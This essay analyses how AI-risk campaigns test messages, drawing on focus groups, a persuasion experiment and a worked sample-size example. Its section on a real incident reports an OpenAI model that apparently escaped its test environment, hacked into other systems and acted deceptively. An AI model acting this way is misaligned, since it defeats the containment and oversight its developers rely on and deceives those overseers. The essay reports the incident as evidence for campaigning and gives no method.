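The British campaign group ControlAI has a small staff that briefs legislators on the risk of extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that campaigners can raise extinction with politicians and be taken seriously. It doesn't show that raising extinction works better than raising other subjects, because ControlAI had no comparison group of legislators who heard only about jobs. The legislators who accepted a briefing may also have been interested already, and signing a statement takes little commitment.

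A legislator in a meeting is also a different audience from a voter looking at a phone. One participant in the British focus groups dismissed the risk of losing control of AI by saying "you can just turn it off". A campaigner can answer that objection in a meeting, but not in a one-sentence message.

Extinction messages can persuade people even when they rank last, because a low rank shows only that other subjects appeal to people more. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening, hopeful and mixed articles about AI catastrophe all raised support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant differences between them.

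The strongest argument for openness is that different dangers call for different policies. Someone who joins a campaign because of layoffs may want money for retraining, which does nothing to keep superintelligence under control. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about present harms could achieve only age limits on chatbots. They hope campaigners will use those harms to argue for broader rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which could later help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy became one cause, "the environment", but describe the comparison as a guide to thinking rather than a prediction.

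The best strategy depends on what the campaign asks for. Outside testing could catch both a chatbot that harms children and a system that evades control, so a campaign for outside testing can honestly start with either. A ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who has heard only about jobs, so a campaign for a ban has to explain the risk of extinction early.

### A real incident instead of executives' warnings

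The three-step strategy comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, an American research firm, held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned dials while listening to a script, then discussed it.

In the July round, Engagious tested a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the August round, details had emerged of one of the summer's break-outs, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, which it calls the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified,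 and warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

Listeners have to trust the person giving a warning, and an executive who warns about AI while selling it invites suspicion. An AI incident gives people something they can judge for themselves. It may make the danger of AI concrete, as pictures of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons, though on a far smaller scale.

But the focus groups can't show how large the effect was, or whether the incident caused it. The August participants were different people. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanizing, and admitting that some of the dangers sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the script more convincing, as could a month of news about AI. In a randomized experiment, two groups would have heard, on the same day,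 scripts that differed only in the incident.

Small samples make this worse, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. If each round had 40 participants, chance alone could easily produce a 20-point difference between rounds in the share who found catastrophe plausible. People in a focus group also influence each other. One confident person who says "this is just like *Terminator*" can sway the rest of the group, so 40 participants provide less information than 40 strangers answering separately.

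Focus groups are better for finding out why a message fails. The British participant who said they would "just turn it off" showed campaigners which objection to answer. Engagious learned that conservatives distrusted "more regulation" but accepted specific rules, and that some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules. A campaign can learn this from 40 people and then test a revised message on thousands.

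In the July round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If larger surveys confirm this, a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that the message people find most convincing will also get the most people to act, which most of these tests assume. In its two experiments, 14,779 British adults each chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade people in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and discussed something neutral with the control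 group. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers tested 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, varying how the models argued. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

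For example, filling the conversation with information about the issue was one of the best ways to raise support in the second experiment. But it was the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

These correlations are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. The true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Opinions may still be related to actions, but the message with the best ratings won't necessarily bring in the most signatures.

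The two effects may differ because they occur in different people. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already had. A campaign has to decide whether it wants to convince doubters or get its supporters to act, because the best message for one may work poorly for the other.

The effect on one action doesn't reliably predict the effect on another. In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the share who gave their charity earnings to the organisation behind it by only 6.1. All of these actions were also fairly easy, and people were paid to have the conversation.

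Sharing is a poor guide to action, as it was in the 63-country climate experiment. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Posts that expressed more moral outrage spread further, but the petitions they linked to did not collect more signatures. In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act. Both results may be right, since angry people may be willing to act but only repost. Neither result shows that making people angrier would make them do more.

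### A better test

Amateur tests of AI warnings are easy to run and often misleading. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* tested four short texts about catastrophic risk on 100 Americans, who each read one, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. There was no control group, and participants judged for themselves whether the text had changed their minds. They could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so someone answering at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. A story about a gradual loss of control got the highest average score, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

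A campaign for the imaginary testing bill could do much better with the following design.

| Part of the test | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Recruit adults from the state, in the same mix of ages and parties as its voters | Committed supporters may react differently from everyone else |
| Messages | Write three versions of each strategy, all ending with the same paragraph about the bill | One bad sentence can't sink a strategy, and everyone gets the same request |
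| Control text | Use an article of the same length on an unrelated subject, followed by the same paragraph | Some people would support the bill without any warning |
| Behaviour | Count who signs a real petition on a separate website | Saying "I would sign" is easier than signing |
| Distress | Ask about tension and worry right after reading, and give the GAD-7 two weeks later | A message can succeed and still harm some readers |
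| Follow-up | After two weeks, also ask about sleep, beliefs about the risk and any contact with legislators | The effect may fade, or the harm may appear later |
| Stopping rule | Fix the number of participants in advance, and say what level of harm would end the test early | Researchers who stop when they like the result will often be wrong |

The GAD-7 measures anxiety over the previous two weeks, so giving it two weeks after people read the message covers exactly the time since they read it. The researchers should warn everyone beforehand that they may read about human extinction, and let them leave at any time. If more people leave one group than another, the comparison becomes unfair, because the people who stay may be those who liked the message. The simplest remedy is to count everyone who leaves as not having signed.

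The test should also measure whether people understood the message, for example by asking them afterward, "Do most AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction?" If a message gets more signatures and also leads more people to answer yes, it may be gaining signatures by misleading people.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 50% of people sign after the control text and the campaign wants to detect a rise to 53%. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

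(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

or about 4,400, to allow for a few unusable answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. A campaign that doesn't know how many people would sign anyway can safely assume about half, because a 3-point rise is hardest to detect near 50%.

Three strategies and a control group would therefore need 17,600 people. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants, or about $1.57 each, so the test would cost roughly $27,700 at that rate, before the follow-up. A campaign that can afford only 1,000 people per group could detect a rise of about 6 points. If it detects no effect, it should report that the effect is probably smaller than that, not that the message failed.

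Choosing between two good messages is much harder than showing that one of them works. If one message gets 53% of people to sign and another gets 54%, a test would need about 39,000 people per group to tell them apart reliably. Most campaigns will never know which of their two best messages works better, so they can choose the one that is more accurate or causes less distress.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant makes a false positive more likely. With five checks, the chance rises from 5% to about 14%. To protect participants, the researchers could still pause to check for harm after 1,000 people in each group have completed the follow-up, and drop any message that raises the share of people scoring 10 or more on the GAD-7 by at least 2 percentage points. If that share is normally 5%, this rule would drop a harmless message about 2% of the time,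 and a message that really raises the share by 3 percentage points about 80% of the time.

Survey participants are paid to read a message, so a survey can't show how people respond when they come across it on their own. *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that researchers at the London School of Economics ran with Extinction Rebellion UK, reaching more than 350,000 Facebook users. Some advertisements urged people to come to local climate events, and others invited them politely. A campaign about AI could test its two best messages the same way and count how many people come to a meeting after seeing each one. It would learn little about distress from this, so it should run the survey first.

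### Can the most effective message mislead?

The winning message in a test usually looks better than it is. Suppose 11 messages are equally good, and chance typically shifts each result by about 2 percentage points. The top scorer will seem about 3 points better than the average by luck alone. Before spending money on the winner, a campaign should test it again on new people, against the control text.

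A more serious mistake is to treat a ranking of messages as a ranking of dangers. If people respond more to messages about water use than to messages about extinction, that doesn't make water use the greater danger. This matters most for reporters, whose job is to inform readers rather than mobilise them. A newspaper that chose its AI stories by how many readers they led to sign petitions would give a distorted picture of the risks, even if every story was accurate.

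Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending such a distortion. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, so a young person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may seem more common than it is. They recommend using vivid stories of present harm to draw attention to AI, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign can tell such a story honestly if it says what is known about how often such suicides happen and doesn't present the chatbot as the only cause.

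Advice about making a message vivid can also be wrong. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, readers found AI stories about a single identifiable victim less vivid than stories about groups of people, although charities often find that one named victim moves people more than a large group does.

The three-step message has its own way of misleading. When a script moves from layoffs to a hacking incident to the end of humanity, each step can make the next seem to follow from it. An honest script would separate what the incident showed from what people fear:

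> This summer an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems. The incident shows that a company can lose control of a system it is testing, but it doesn't prove that AI could wipe out humanity. Some scientists think AI never will, while others fear that such a failure in a much more powerful system could be impossible to reverse.

Leading with jobs or children can mislead people about the campaign's purpose. Suppose a group that exists to prevent extinction runs advertisements only about jobs. Each advertisement may be true, but a supporter who gives $50 to protect jobs doesn't know what the group will do with the money. If a journalist later reveals the group's main purpose, supporters may feel tricked, and opponents will say its concern for workers was fake.

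The group can avoid this without putting extinction in every headline. It can campaign about jobs if it is also working on jobs, and state its main concern where people will see it before they sign or give money: "We support this bill mainly because we think advanced AI could escape human control. It would also protect people from unsafe products today." The campaign could include that statement in its test to find out how many fewer people sign when they see it. If signatures fall sharply, many of the people who signed without seeing the statement were supporting something other than what the campaign wants.
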